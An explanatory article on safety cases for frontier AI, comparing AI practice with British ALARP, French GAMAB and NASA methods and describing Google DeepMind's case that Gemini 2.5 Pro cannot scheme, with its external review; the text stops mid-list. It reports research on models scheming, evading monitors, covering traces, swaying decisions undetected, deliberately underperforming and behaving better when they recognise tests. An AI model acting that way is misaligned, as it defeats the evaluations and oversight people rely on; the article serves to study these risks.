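# Safety cases for frontier AI: showing that a system is safe enough or comparing mitigations under uncertainty

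## What is a safety case, and what can it be asked to show?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms write safety cases, and a regulator commonly has to approve one before granting a licence. Since 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have tried to apply the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models. But nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable model is safe enough. Some critics conclude that developers should instead argue only that the safeguards they chose do better, on stated criteria, than the others they could have chosen with the time, money and knowledge they had.

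### The parts of a safety case

Much of the AI literature takes its definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced models, quoted the ministry's Defence Standard 00-56 when it set out its research programme. The standard requires a safety case's argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" and to concern a given application in a given environment.

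A collection of test results does not meet this definition. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the developer has to conclude that the system poses no unacceptable risk, and showing that its staff followed good practice or ran the latest tests is not enough. The developer also bears the burden of proof, since reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe.

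A safety case starts with a top claim, which defines what "safe enough" means. Sub-claims are smaller statements that together imply the top claim. Evidence is the observable material that supports the sub-claims, such as test results, expert judgements and records of procedures. The argument explains why the evidence supports the sub-claims and why the sub-claims imply the top claim. The context specifies which system, users and period the case covers.

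For example, suppose a company wants to offer a model to anyone with an online account, and the only harm being considered is a cyberattack that kills at least 1,000 people. The numerical limit below comes from a sketch by Buhl and colleagues. The reasoning follows the pattern in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) for an inability argument, which is an argument that a model lacks the capability needed to cause a given harm.

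- Top claim: the chance that the model causes such an attack is below one in ten million per year.
- Context: users reach the model only through the company's servers. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, after which the company must write a new one.
- Sub-claim 1: a red team (specialists who play the attacker) has found the ways in which someone could use the model for such an attack, and has missed none that matters.
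- Sub-claim 2: a model that fails a chosen set of test tasks cannot help with any of those ways.
- Sub-claim 3: the model fails the tasks, even after engineers have trained a copy specifically to pass them.
- Evidence: the red team's report, the experts' reasons for choosing the tasks, and the test results with the scripts that produced them.
- Argument: if every route to the harm runs through the tasks, and the model cannot do the tasks, then the model cannot cause the harm.

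An outsider could repeat the tests behind sub-claim 3, but sub-claim 1 is much harder to support because nobody can test for a route that nobody has thought of. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team is unlikely to consider every strategy, so they aim to show only that it finds strategies about as well as real attackers would. It is also hard to see how any of this evidence would yield a figure like one in ten million. Buhl and colleagues offer their sketch as an illustration and do not claim that a case built this way would be sound.

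Engineers usually draw a safety case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed at the University of York, claims are called "goals", a "strategy" explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, and a "solution" points to a piece of evidence. Adelard's *Goal structuring notation* also describes symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body, maintains the *GSN Community Standard*, now in its third version (2021).

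Adelard, a safety engineering firm, developed the other common notation, Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE). It has only the three elements in its name, and it uses "argument" in a narrower sense, for the link that explains how a particular claim is supported.

According to Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, an author may leave out the argument linking a claim to its evidence where the intended audience already understands the reasoning well. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), two safety researchers and a lawyer, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* to a template from AISI's researchers in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without such an argument. Adelard's exception hardly covers that case, because people in the field disagree about how far a system's failure in a test rules out a real attack.

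### How the idea reached AI

British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Clymer and colleagues published the first detailed framework for frontier AI in March 2024. They defined a safety case as a rationale for concluding that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed deployment period stays below a threshold, such as 0.1%. In their six-step procedure, the developer describes everything it wants to deploy (models, other software, the people who review outputs), defines "catastrophe" as a list of specific unacceptable outcomes, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then divides the deployment into subsystems, estimates the risk from each one acting alone, and estimates the risk from subsystems acting together.

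A paper by Buhl and colleagues later that year gave more attention to institutions: who writes the case, who reviews it, who decides, and whether a regulator should require one. The top claim was still unsettled. Clymer and colleagues consider harms on the order of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars, while Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit covers events with at least 1,000 deaths. If the deployment period is one year, the first limit is ten thousand times looser than the second. Neither paper recommends its figure, but a model could easily meet the first limit and still far exceed the second.

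AISI began its programme in the same year. It reasoned that capability tests were enough for the models of the time, which were too weak to cause harms such as an irreversible loss of human control, but that showing stronger models to be safe would require other kinds of argument. It therefore planned "sketches", which are detailed guesses at what a safety case built on a particular safety method would contain. Its partners included Apollo Research, Redwood Research and two frontier AI companies. AISI warned readers not to expect the 2024 sketches to be "high-confidence". They were meant to map open problems while there was still time to work on them.

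AISI's *Safety Cases* page lists a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks (December 2024), a sketch of a case that relies on monitoring and containing a model (January 2025), a general account of the approach (February 2025), a sketch in which AI systems debate one another to help humans supervise them (May 2025), and a worked example for safeguards against misuse (June 2025). AISI released the template as a proof of concept and noted that a full case would also have to cover matters such as a company's safety culture and staff training. In early 2025, AISI researchers Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". One thing they did not yet know was how to specify the top claim.

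Developers have since published safety cases, and outsiders have begun to check them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models are incapable of scheming, or covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The reviewers found new concerns serious enough to affect what the case covers and whether a decision-maker could use it.

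Feakins and colleagues think that the AI field uses the term "safety case" without following enough of the practice behind it. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and that test flights only confirm part of that. Much of the AI work starts from a finished model and relies on nobody having found anything wrong with it. If none of the older techniques carries over, the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to expect success here. That seems logically right, but the criticism is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who describe a safety case as a document that the developer starts during design and keeps updating after release.

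### Two questions

Companies, meanwhile, have to decide about models now. They can put two different questions to the evidence, and it helps to state both exactly.

A mitigation is any measure that lowers the chance or the severity of harm, including restricted access and not deploying at all. The residual risk is what remains once the mitigations are in place. The sufficiency question is: "Is the residual risk below the limit?" The comparison question is: "Which available option does best on our criteria?" Those criteria may include cost, delay and lost usefulness as well as risk. Either question can have an answer while the other has none:

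- Filter A misses 2 attacks in 100 and filter B misses 10, but nobody knows how many attackers will try. A is better; whether A is enough is unknown.
- The model is too weak to help any attacker, with or without a filter. The risk is below the limit; which filter is better is unknown.

The expected harm is N × s × h, where N is the number of attacks, s is the share that the filter misses, and h is the average harm of an attack that gets through. If filter A misses 2% of attacks and filter B misses 10%, A leaves a fifth of the harm that B leaves, whatever N and h are, because they cancel in the ratio. Whether filter A keeps the expected harm below a fixed limit does depend on N and h. On average, it lets through 0.2 attacks out of 10, but 200 out of 10,000.

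This is the main attraction of comparing mitigations, but it depends on N and h being the same under both filters and on the test attacks resembling real ones. If attackers learn to get round filter A faster than filter B, the ranking can flip. Even a correct ranking doesn't help much if every option leaves the risk far above any tolerable limit.

Meeting a risk limit is not always enough. British safety regulators expect operators to cut risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means considering the alternatives.

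### Three comparisons that people confuse

A company that calls its new model "safer" may be making any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the model is less dangerous than last year's, that its new filter works better than the old one, or that the world is better off with the model than without it.

A baseline comparison sets a whole system against a reference. Buhl and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose safety cases often aim to show that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. Such a comparison can show that a system is safe enough, because the baseline serves as the risk limit, but only if people accept the baseline's own risk. Societies have lived with human drivers for a century. An AI company that compares its new model with its previous one, however, may be using a baseline that nobody ever showed to be safe enough.

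Comparing mitigations means keeping the model fixed and changing the safeguards. Feakins and colleagues cite a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, who used a training method called deliberative alignment to reduce the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. This is good evidence for using the method, but it does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues note that in ordinary safety practice, a named "risk owner" has to decide whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it.

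Anyone deciding whether to deploy a model has to count what users would lose without it, because withholding the model will nearly always look best on risk alone. They also have to consider carefully what would happen without the release. The company may keep using the model internally, which Clymer and colleagues treat as a deployment in its own right, and other companies may offer something similar. The comparison should therefore use marginal risk, meaning the risk that the release adds to what would exist without it.

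### Deciding with too little time and too little knowledge

Different kinds of safety work compete for a developer's limited staff, computing power and time. Buhl and colleagues want different parts of the company to write, review and stress-test a safety case, but the people able to do this are often the people who could be building safeguards. Training a copy of the model to behave as dangerously as it can on the test tasks takes computing power. Time is limited if a rival will soon have a comparable model, and weeks used for one task are not available for another. Two engineers with two free weeks might run more tests, which would narrow the estimate of the risk, or build a second filter, which would probably lower the risk but leave the estimate as uncertain as before. A company that must show its system is safe enough has reason to prefer the tests, while a company comparing options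 can weigh the tests against the filter.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that safety cases used to be decent evidence that their writers understood the system, but no longer are when companies work under release pressure and use AI to generate the paperwork.

Uncertainty is a separate problem, and extra staff will not always solve it. Some of it concerns capabilities, because users may find better ways of prompting a model after release, and a future model might deliberately underperform in tests. Some of it concerns threat models, which describe who or what could cause a harm and by which steps. When AISI set out its programme, it listed wide disagreement among researchers over whether capable models will try to subvert the measures meant to control them. A developer cannot settle that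 disagreement by running another evaluation on its current model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question the conditions under which safety cases suit deployment decisions when the risks are uncertain and hard to model.

Barrett and colleagues respond by separating the decision from the safety justification. They propose that a decision-maker must understand the argument for safety, the system in its setting, the decision itself, and the reasons for framing the decision that way. The decision-maker must also record what they do not understand and whether it matters. The team tried this on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. They devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but have not yet given them to anyone, so it is unknown whether the tests measure much. It seems from the exercise that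 changing one of these elements can sometimes resolve a problem with another. For instance, a company that cannot support a safety claim about open release might be able to support one about release to a few hundred vetted users for three months.

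## How do other industries decide that a system is safe enough?

British safety regulators require operators both to meet a risk limit and to compare possible safety measures. A plant whose risk is above the limit normally may not run. Below the limit, the operator must still look for further safety measures and adopt each one unless its cost is far out of proportion to the risk it removes. French railway rules rely on a comparison with existing systems. NASA sets a minimum level of safety and also compares designs.

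### The British scheme

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, sorts risks into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). In the unacceptable region, HSE rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue. In the broadly acceptable region, the risks are like those that people treat as trivial in daily life. Between these is the tolerable region, where people put up with risks in return for benefits such as jobs or electricity, on condition that the operator keeps the risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

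HSE gives these boundaries for risks of death:

| Who or what is at risk | Boundary | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| A worker | 1 in 1,000 per year | Unacceptable above this |
| A member of the public, exposed in society's wider interest | 1 in 10,000 per year | Unacceptable above this |
| People in and around one major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 per year for an accident that kills 50 or more | Unacceptable above this |
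| Any individual | 1 in 1,000,000 per year | Broadly acceptable below this |

HSE treats the figures as guidelines. The figure for accidents with 50 deaths comes from the debate over industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the danger to people living nearby, and ministers judged it just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. HSE cautions that the figure may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam. No similar debate about a specific AI system has yet produced a figure for tolerable risk.

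HSE uses both a limit and a comparison of costs and benefits because, it argues, each fails when used alone. Fixed limits tend to push assessors towards unrealistic worst cases, while weighing costs against benefits sets no upper limit on risk. A third approach, requiring the best available technology, ignores cost. HSE notes that it would require furniture makers to install the clean rooms used in medicines factories.

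The limits rarely matter in practice. In 1999/2000 the death rate in British construction was 1 in 21,438, less than a twentieth of the limit for workers. Most of the pressure on operators therefore comes from ALARP, which applies even in the broadly acceptable region wherever a reasonably practicable measure exists.

The ALARP test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner should have shored up an underground road that collapsed and killed a miner. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes the court's explanation that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner has to weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. The owner can refuse a measure only by showing that the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk, and has to take it if the two are about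 equal. Under another judgment that HSE quotes, cost carries less weight as the risk grows.

Offshore operators had to start writing safety cases after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil and gas platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, criticised the government's inspections as superficial. He recommended requiring every operator to identify the major hazards of its own installation and show that it had them under control. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made this a legal requirement, and the Health and Safety Executive had to accept the safety case before an installation could operate.

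This moved much of the work of finding dangers from the inspector to the company that ran the platform. The arrangement appeals to people in AI governance because developers know far more about their models than any government office does. But it also means that the safety argument is made by a company that wants to show its system is safe, a weakness later exposed by the inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft.

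### An ALARP calculation

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives an example of this weighing, in which a process at a chemical plant could explode and kill 20 people. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will run for 25 years. The example uses money values from 2003. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives the current figure, £2,264,000 per fatal injury in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 is for the human cost and the rest is for financial costs such as lost output.

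The plant meets the limits. Even somebody who never left the site would have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in the explosion, a hundred times below the limit for workers. The operator still has to do this sum:

- Expected deaths over the life of the plant: 20 × 0.00001 × 25 = 0.005.
- Value of preventing them: 0.005 × £2,264,000 = £11,320.
- Disproportion factor: 10, so the operator can refuse a measure only if it costs more than ten times its benefit. HSE thinks a higher factor unlikely for this plant, and an operator who wants a lower one has to justify it.
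- The most that the operator might have to spend to eliminate the risk: £113,200.

(Injuries, which made up more than a quarter of the benefit in HSE's version, would raise the total.)

Suppose the operator has two options. Installing an automatic shut-off valve would cost £40,000 and remove 80% of the risk. Switching to a process that cannot explode would cost £300,000 and remove all of it.

| Option | Cost | Benefit | Cost ÷ benefit |
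|---|---|---|---|
| Valve | £40,000 | £9,056 | 4.4 |
| New process | £300,000 | £11,320 | 26.5 |
| New process, with the valve already in place | £300,000 | £2,264 | 132.5 |

The operator has to fit at least the valve, although the plant was already within the limits and the valve costs more than four times what it saves.

The decision on the new process is close. HSE notes that the inputs to such a calculation can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that exceeding the disproportion factor by less than this is not a compelling reason to refuse a measure. Here the ratio of cost to benefit is 26.5, which exceeds the disproportion factor of 10 by a factor of only 2.65. Slides from a 2006 meeting of British pipeline operators (UKOPA, 2006) put the disproportion factor at "rarely" above about 30, and at 30 the operator would have to install the new process.

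If the operator fits the valve first, however, the ratio for the new process rises to 132.5 and the process is no longer justified. Under HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, assessors compare costs and benefits relative to the baseline risk, so the result depends heavily on which baseline they start from.

HSE also does not let an operator use a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, or to depart from recognised good practice unless the alternative is at least as effective. According to slides from the Ministry of Defence (2019), HSE will not consider an operator's size or financial position either. If safety work only delays production, for example by leaving oil in the field for a few more months, the operator can count the interest and some extra running costs, but not the value of the oil. An AI company would probably object to that rule, because customers who leave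 during a delay may not come back.

Even industries with long accident records struggle to apply the test of reasonable practicability consistently. Godfrey and Hines (2026), both directors at Britain's rail regulator, write in *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* that a review by the regulator found companies applied the test inconsistently. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, has since used a new cost-benefit tool on recommendations from accident investigators. After a collision near Salisbury, it decided that changing older signal-protection equipment was not reasonably practicable. After a derailment in Norfolk and a collision with a fallen tree in Dundee, it decided that better control of trackside vegetation was worth the money. An AI developer deciding whether a second misuse filter is reasonably practicable would have much less evidence to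 use.

### French railways and NASA

The French railway rule requires a new transport system to be at least as safe as existing systems that provide a comparable service. It is called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good").

The word "overall" lets designers trade one hazard against another. If an existing metro line had four deaths per billion journeys, three from collisions and one from doors, a driverless line with one death from collisions and two from doors would pass, even though its doors are more dangerous. Nobody has to decide from scratch how many deaths are tolerable, because passengers already accept the existing metro. But unlike ALARP, GAMAB does not require designers to consider whether a cheap door sensor would save another life.

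GAMAB works when there is a comparable system with a known record. A frontier model with new capabilities has no such comparison for the tasks that cause most concern. Some AI companies' policies use a related idea, marginal risk, which also raises the question of whether a rival's model should count as the baseline.

NASA's *System Safety Handbook* (2011) makes comparing alternatives part of the design process. Engineers draw up alternative designs and estimate each one's safety, such as the probability of losing the crew, along with its technical performance, cost and schedule. Decision-makers then choose a design based on these estimates and their uncertainties.

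At NASA, the project team must then argue in a "risk-informed safety case" that the system is adequately safe. The system has to meet a minimum tolerable level of safety and be as safe as reasonably practicable. It meets the second requirement when any further gain in safety would disproportionately worsen the other measures.

Suppose the minimum level of safety is a 1 in 200 chance of losing the crew, and three capsule designs have chances of 1 in 150, 1 in 300 and 1 in 500. The 1 in 150 design fails, however cheap it is. The 1 in 300 design meets the minimum, but that alone doesn't justify choosing it. If the 1 in 500 design costs 2% more and flies just as well, the team will have trouble defending the 1 in 300 design.

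NASA's approach is close to what critics of AI safety cases want, because the team compares options early enough to change the design. But NASA also requires a minimum level of safety, so if all three capsules fell short, the team could not justify flying even the best one.

HSE similarly places an activity in the unacceptable region, and considers banning it, if it is so dangerous and hard to control that nobody can find a measure they are confident would work. Britain banned 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, on these grounds in 1967. Both bodies use comparison to go beyond a minimum level of safety, but don't accept it as a substitute for meeting that minimum. Their approach therefore gives little support to critics who want AI developers to compare mitigations because developers cannot show that their systems are safe enough.

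### What AI developers leave out

According to Feakins and colleagues, most AI safety cases skip the long process of risk reduction that other industries go through before arguing that a system is safe. A safety engineer first tries to eliminate a hazard. If that is impossible, the engineer tries to make the harm less likely or less severe, then documents the remaining risk. This process continues from the first design until the system is retired.

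By the time an AI developer decides whether to deploy a model, it has already made many choices that affect the risk, such as whether to filter weapons-related material out of the training data or whether to use an architecture whose reasoning is harder to read. Feakins and colleagues also criticise AISI researchers for implying that evidence about a company's culture matters only for weak systems. They think a more capable model probably needs a more careful organisation around it.

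One example concerns a model that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developer cannot remove every relevant fact from the training data, so it uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Some requests still succeed, so the developer adds deliberative alignment to deal with some of those. The person responsible for the risk might then accept that the human feedback also makes the model flatter users more.

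The example shows the order of the work, but not how much risk each step removes, what each step costs, or what else the developer could have done. An HSE inspector would need all of this to judge whether the remaining risk is ALARP. A short illustration perhaps need not include these details, but they are the ones AI developers find hardest to supply.

Applying ALARP takes more knowledge than some other comparisons. A company can rank two filters without knowing the number of attacks, because that number cancels out, but it needs the number to decide whether a filter is worth £1 million a year. Halving the risk could be worth far more than that or almost nothing, depending on how large the risk was.

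HSE avoids many such calculations by expecting operators to follow recognised good practice whatever the estimated risk. It looks for good practice in legislation, approved codes and published standards, and acknowledges that there may be none for a new hazard. Feakins and colleagues consider the lack of established standards one of the most significant obstacles to safety cases for advanced AI. If standards existed, a developer could at least check whether it had done what a competent developer does, without first estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

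### Does "gross disproportion" mean anything for a catastrophe?

Engineers usually assess a risk by combining its probability with its severity. Feakins and colleagues note that if a deployment had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They think the ALARP principle ("as low as reasonably practicable") eases this problem, because the person responsible can choose to deploy once the burden of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

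It is hard to see how ALARP works if the severity really is infinite. Any reduction in the probability of the catastrophe would then have an infinite benefit, and no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. Withholding the model is also a mitigation, so ALARP would forbid deployment permanently. If withholding it left some chance of the same catastrophe by another route, the expected harm would be infinite either way, and the difference between the two options would be undefined.

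Using a finite value makes the sum possible, but the answer then depends almost entirely on the probability. Take eight billion deaths, HSE's £2,264,000 per death and a disproportion factor of 10. The most that a developer would have to spend to eliminate the risk is:

| Chance of extinction per year | Expected deaths per year | Required spending per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | £181 billion |
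| 1 in a billion | 8 | £181 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | £181,000 |

No known test of an AI model could tell these three probabilities apart.

For a smaller catastrophe that kills exactly 1,000 people, Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one in ten million per year gives an expected loss of 0.0001 deaths per year, valued at £226. If the developer must spend up to 10 times that amount to reduce the risk further, its spending is capped at £2,264 a year. Either the limit is so strict that little more needs to be done once it is met, or the money value leaves out much of what people mind about a disaster.

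The value of a prevented fatality was never meant for disasters on the scale of extinction. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising policies, explains that it measures small changes in the risk of death, not the value of a life. What people would pay for a slightly safer road is a poor guide to what they would pay to avoid the death of everyone. HSE does not insist on weighing every risk, because it believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept exposure to the hazard, however small the likelihood.

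"Gross disproportion" therefore has a usable meaning for an explosion that would kill 20 people and occurs at a known rate. For a cyberattack that would kill 1,000, it depends on a probability that developers cannot yet estimate well. For extinction, it seems to have almost no meaning until someone decides, on other grounds, what probability is tolerable.

### Is engineering the wrong model?

Some AI safety researchers think the comparison with engineering is misleading. An aircraft has many parts that engineers understand and can test, and the hard part is managing how they combine. A frontier AI system may have only a few components, but the most important one is a model whose workings nobody understands well. The system may also face an adversary, either a user who wants to misuse the model or the model itself. These researchers think a better comparison is protecting an organisation from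 a disloyal employee.

Safety engineers multiply the failure rates of independent safeguards, but an adversary can undermine that calculation. If a valve fails once in 100 demands and its backup independently fails once in 100, both fail together about once in 10,000 demands. Two filters that each miss one attack in 100 may together miss more than one in 10,000, because an attacker can search for a prompt that gets past both. An attacker can also keep trying, and 100 independent attempts against a filter that stops 99% of them have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

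Older industries do face saboteurs and terrorists, but they have mostly handled those threats separately from safety. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI researchers for running the two together. They note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate, and they cite research on the practical difficulties of moving from one to the other. This separation also supports the objection, because much of the track record that makes safety cases attractive comes from settings where nobody was trying to make the system fail.

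One reply is that the difficulty comes from gaps in knowledge that research could fill. If developers learned how to build models that reliably do not turn against them, a safety case would not have to treat the model as an adversary, though it would still have to deal with human attackers. Critics of the analogy can accept this and still doubt that the research will be finished in time.

Others defend the requirement without relying on the analogy. They argue that companies would have a reason to pay for safety research, and less reason to race one another, if they had to show that their risks were acceptable. But if an adequate safety case is whatever satisfies the regulator, a regulator who doesn't take the main dangers seriously, or a government that wants a model released, can make the requirement very weak. A law that lists specific measures is harder to weaken but adapts less well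 to new kinds of model.

The objection weakens the calculations more than the rest of the method. A developer facing an adversary cannot assume that the failure rate from last month's tests will hold next month, but it can still look for better safeguards, explain why it rejected others, and refuse to deploy if no safeguard is good enough.

Other people value the comparison with aviation and nuclear power because AI does so badly in it. One informal guess is that a safety case for a very powerful but opaque model, relying on expensive safeguards, might get the risk of disaster down to between 1% and 5%. Even people who can imagine accepting such a risk, for instance if war were imminent, find it horrifying. Spread evenly over ten years, a 1% risk is about 1 in 1,000 per year, which is five times the level HSE would call intolerable for an industrial accident with 50 deaths.

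## How is an argument made that a frontier model is safe enough?

Researchers have written detailed safety cases for at least two kinds of danger. In 2025, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. That year, researchers from Redwood Research, AISI and elsewhere also published an example safety case for a model that could help an attacker if its safeguards failed.

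### Building the argument

Suppose a company wants to sell access to a model that finds flaws in software, and fears that criminals will use it to shut down hospitals. (The numbers here are only for illustration.)

The company first defines a harm and a limit on how much the model may add to its likelihood. The harm might be a cyberattack that closes an emergency department for more than a day, and the limit might be that the model adds at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of such an attack. If the company wrote only "a serious attack on a hospital", two reviewers could agree about all the evidence and still disagree about whether the model was safe enough.

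Then the company lists threat models. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance institute GovAI, breaks the risk into what attackers can do, whether they are willing to do it, and how much damage would follow. The company could assess the same three factors for a ransomware gang, an amateur, a hospital employee with a grudge, and the model itself going beyond its instructions while it tests a customer's network. It would have few examples to work from, because GovAI found few published risk models that explain how AI cyber capabilities might cause harm.

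The list may also grow late in the process. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers in aviation or nuclear power build a system to a specification, while AI developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it.

Next, the company splits the top claim into sub-claims, one for each of the four threat models. If each threat model adds less than 1 in 4,000 per year, the total is below 1 in 1,000, because the chance that at least one attack happens cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. The company also needs a fifth sub-claim, that no other route matters. If it has overlooked a route that adds 1 in 500, the top claim is false even if the other four sub-claims are true.

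Each sub-claim then needs evidence. For the sub-claim about amateurs, the company could run a trial in which beginners attack a copy of a hospital network, some with the model and some without. It cannot recruit a ransomware gang for a trial, so for the sub-claim about gangs it would probably rely on the judgement of people who have investigated them.

The company should also look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would break a step of the argument if true. For example, the beginners in the trial had two days, while a real attacker might spend months. The company can run a longer trial, or narrow the claim to attackers who give up quickly and deal with patient attackers elsewhere. It can also accept the doubt as part of the residual risk, but then it has to estimate that risk and explain why it is acceptable.

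Finally, the case needs an expiry condition, such as a date, a new version of the model, access to a new tool, or a test score that the model has not yet reached. When a business builds its product on another company's model, the supplier may change that model without notice. Lee and colleagues note that such a business cannot assume its customers are using the version it assessed.

### Types of argument

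Most safety cases for frontier models use one or more of these arguments:

- An inability argument needs evidence that the model fails at relevant tasks even after skilled people have tried hard to make it succeed.
- A safeguards argument claims that the model could cause the harm or help with it, but that the measures around it prevent this. The developer needs results from testers who attacked those measures with at least the skill and resources of the expected attackers.
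- A trustworthiness argument claims that the model could cause the harm but will not. For this the developer needs evidence that the model's good behaviour in tests continues when nobody is testing it.

In their 2024 framework, Clymer and colleagues added a fourth type for much more powerful systems, in which people defer to AI advisers that have proved credible. For misuse, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses only the first two types, relying on inability until a model has dangerous capabilities and on safeguards after that.

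But a developer that moves on to arguing from safeguards still needs some claims about inability. AISI gives the example of a safety case about misuse, which also has to show that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally, because a filter that stops every malicious user might not stop the model from causing harm itself.

Trustworthiness is hard to show because a model may notice that it is being tested. According to *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the researchers used an automated tester set up for red-teaming. The models sometimes recognised that a scenario was a test, and usually behaved more safely when they did, so misbehaviour could be more common outside tests. It could also be less common, because the researchers built the scenarios to look for sabotage and ordinary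 work may offer fewer opportunities for it.

### Google DeepMind's case against scheming

Google DeepMind's argument is mainly about inability. Phuong and colleagues at the company published it in May 2025. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes it, the logic is short:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness.
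2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

Situational awareness means that a model knows facts about itself and its surroundings, can use them to get things done, and looks for more. The conclusion follows if both premises are true. DeepMind tested for both stealth and situational awareness, so the argument could still hold if the tests were wrong about one of them. If Gemini turned out to be stealthier than the tests suggested, a lack of situational awareness would still be enough to support the conclusion.

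The first premise rests on a comparison with employees. DeepMind considered a model that sabotages code or research, or steers the company's decisions. DeepMind argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same.

For the second premise, DeepMind ran five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. The stealth tasks included covering up traces, getting past a monitoring system, breaking rules as part of a long strategy, and influencing a person's decision. In most of the awareness tasks, the model worked on a computer and could finish only by noticing and changing something about its own setup. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the more demanding stealth tasks and failed most of the awareness tasks. It did better at influencing people, a task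 in which models swayed decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors for up to four months. It also listed many defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail. For instance, the human scores used for comparison came from very few people, and a model might deliberately underperform.

### What the external reviewers found

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months, and published their findings in April 2026. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. They used Assurance 2.0, a method that aims for a case that leaves no credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Reviewers using this method first read the case separately and note their doubts. They then build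 their own model of the system, look for routes to harm, weigh the evidence, and write "counter-cases", structured arguments that the original case does not justify its conclusion.

The problems began with the top claim in DeepMind's diagram, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The reviewers found no definition of severe harm, so they had to define it themselves as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

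DeepMind also had not described the system its claim covered, so it was unclear whether the claim applied only to the language model or also to the software, tools and memory that would surround it in use. The reviewers drew up a plausible system with eleven components, including an access-control layer, a monitor and a human reviewer. DeepMind's evaluations tested only the language model, but the other components could supply what the model lacks. For example, a model that cannot work out where it is running may not need to if an engineer has put the network documentation in its prompt.

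The safety case covered "internal deployment". This could mean use at Google DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees and controls Android, Chrome and Search. A model with access to the update system of a browser used by billions of people could do far more damage than one that helps a research team write experiments.

The reviewers also could not tell whether the case had supported the deployment decision or was only a piece of research. The public summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's properties cites the case, but a later company framework describes this part of the company's approach as exploratory. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about Anthropic's later pilot report on sabotage risk, Sam Bowman of Anthropic described the report as the first thing from a frontier company that one could reasonably call a safety case for loss of control through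 misalignment, so he apparently did not count DeepMind's.

The reviewers' most important objection concerns the comparison with employees. DeepMind's diagram includes the claim that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers gave two counter-examples:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimated loss of $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
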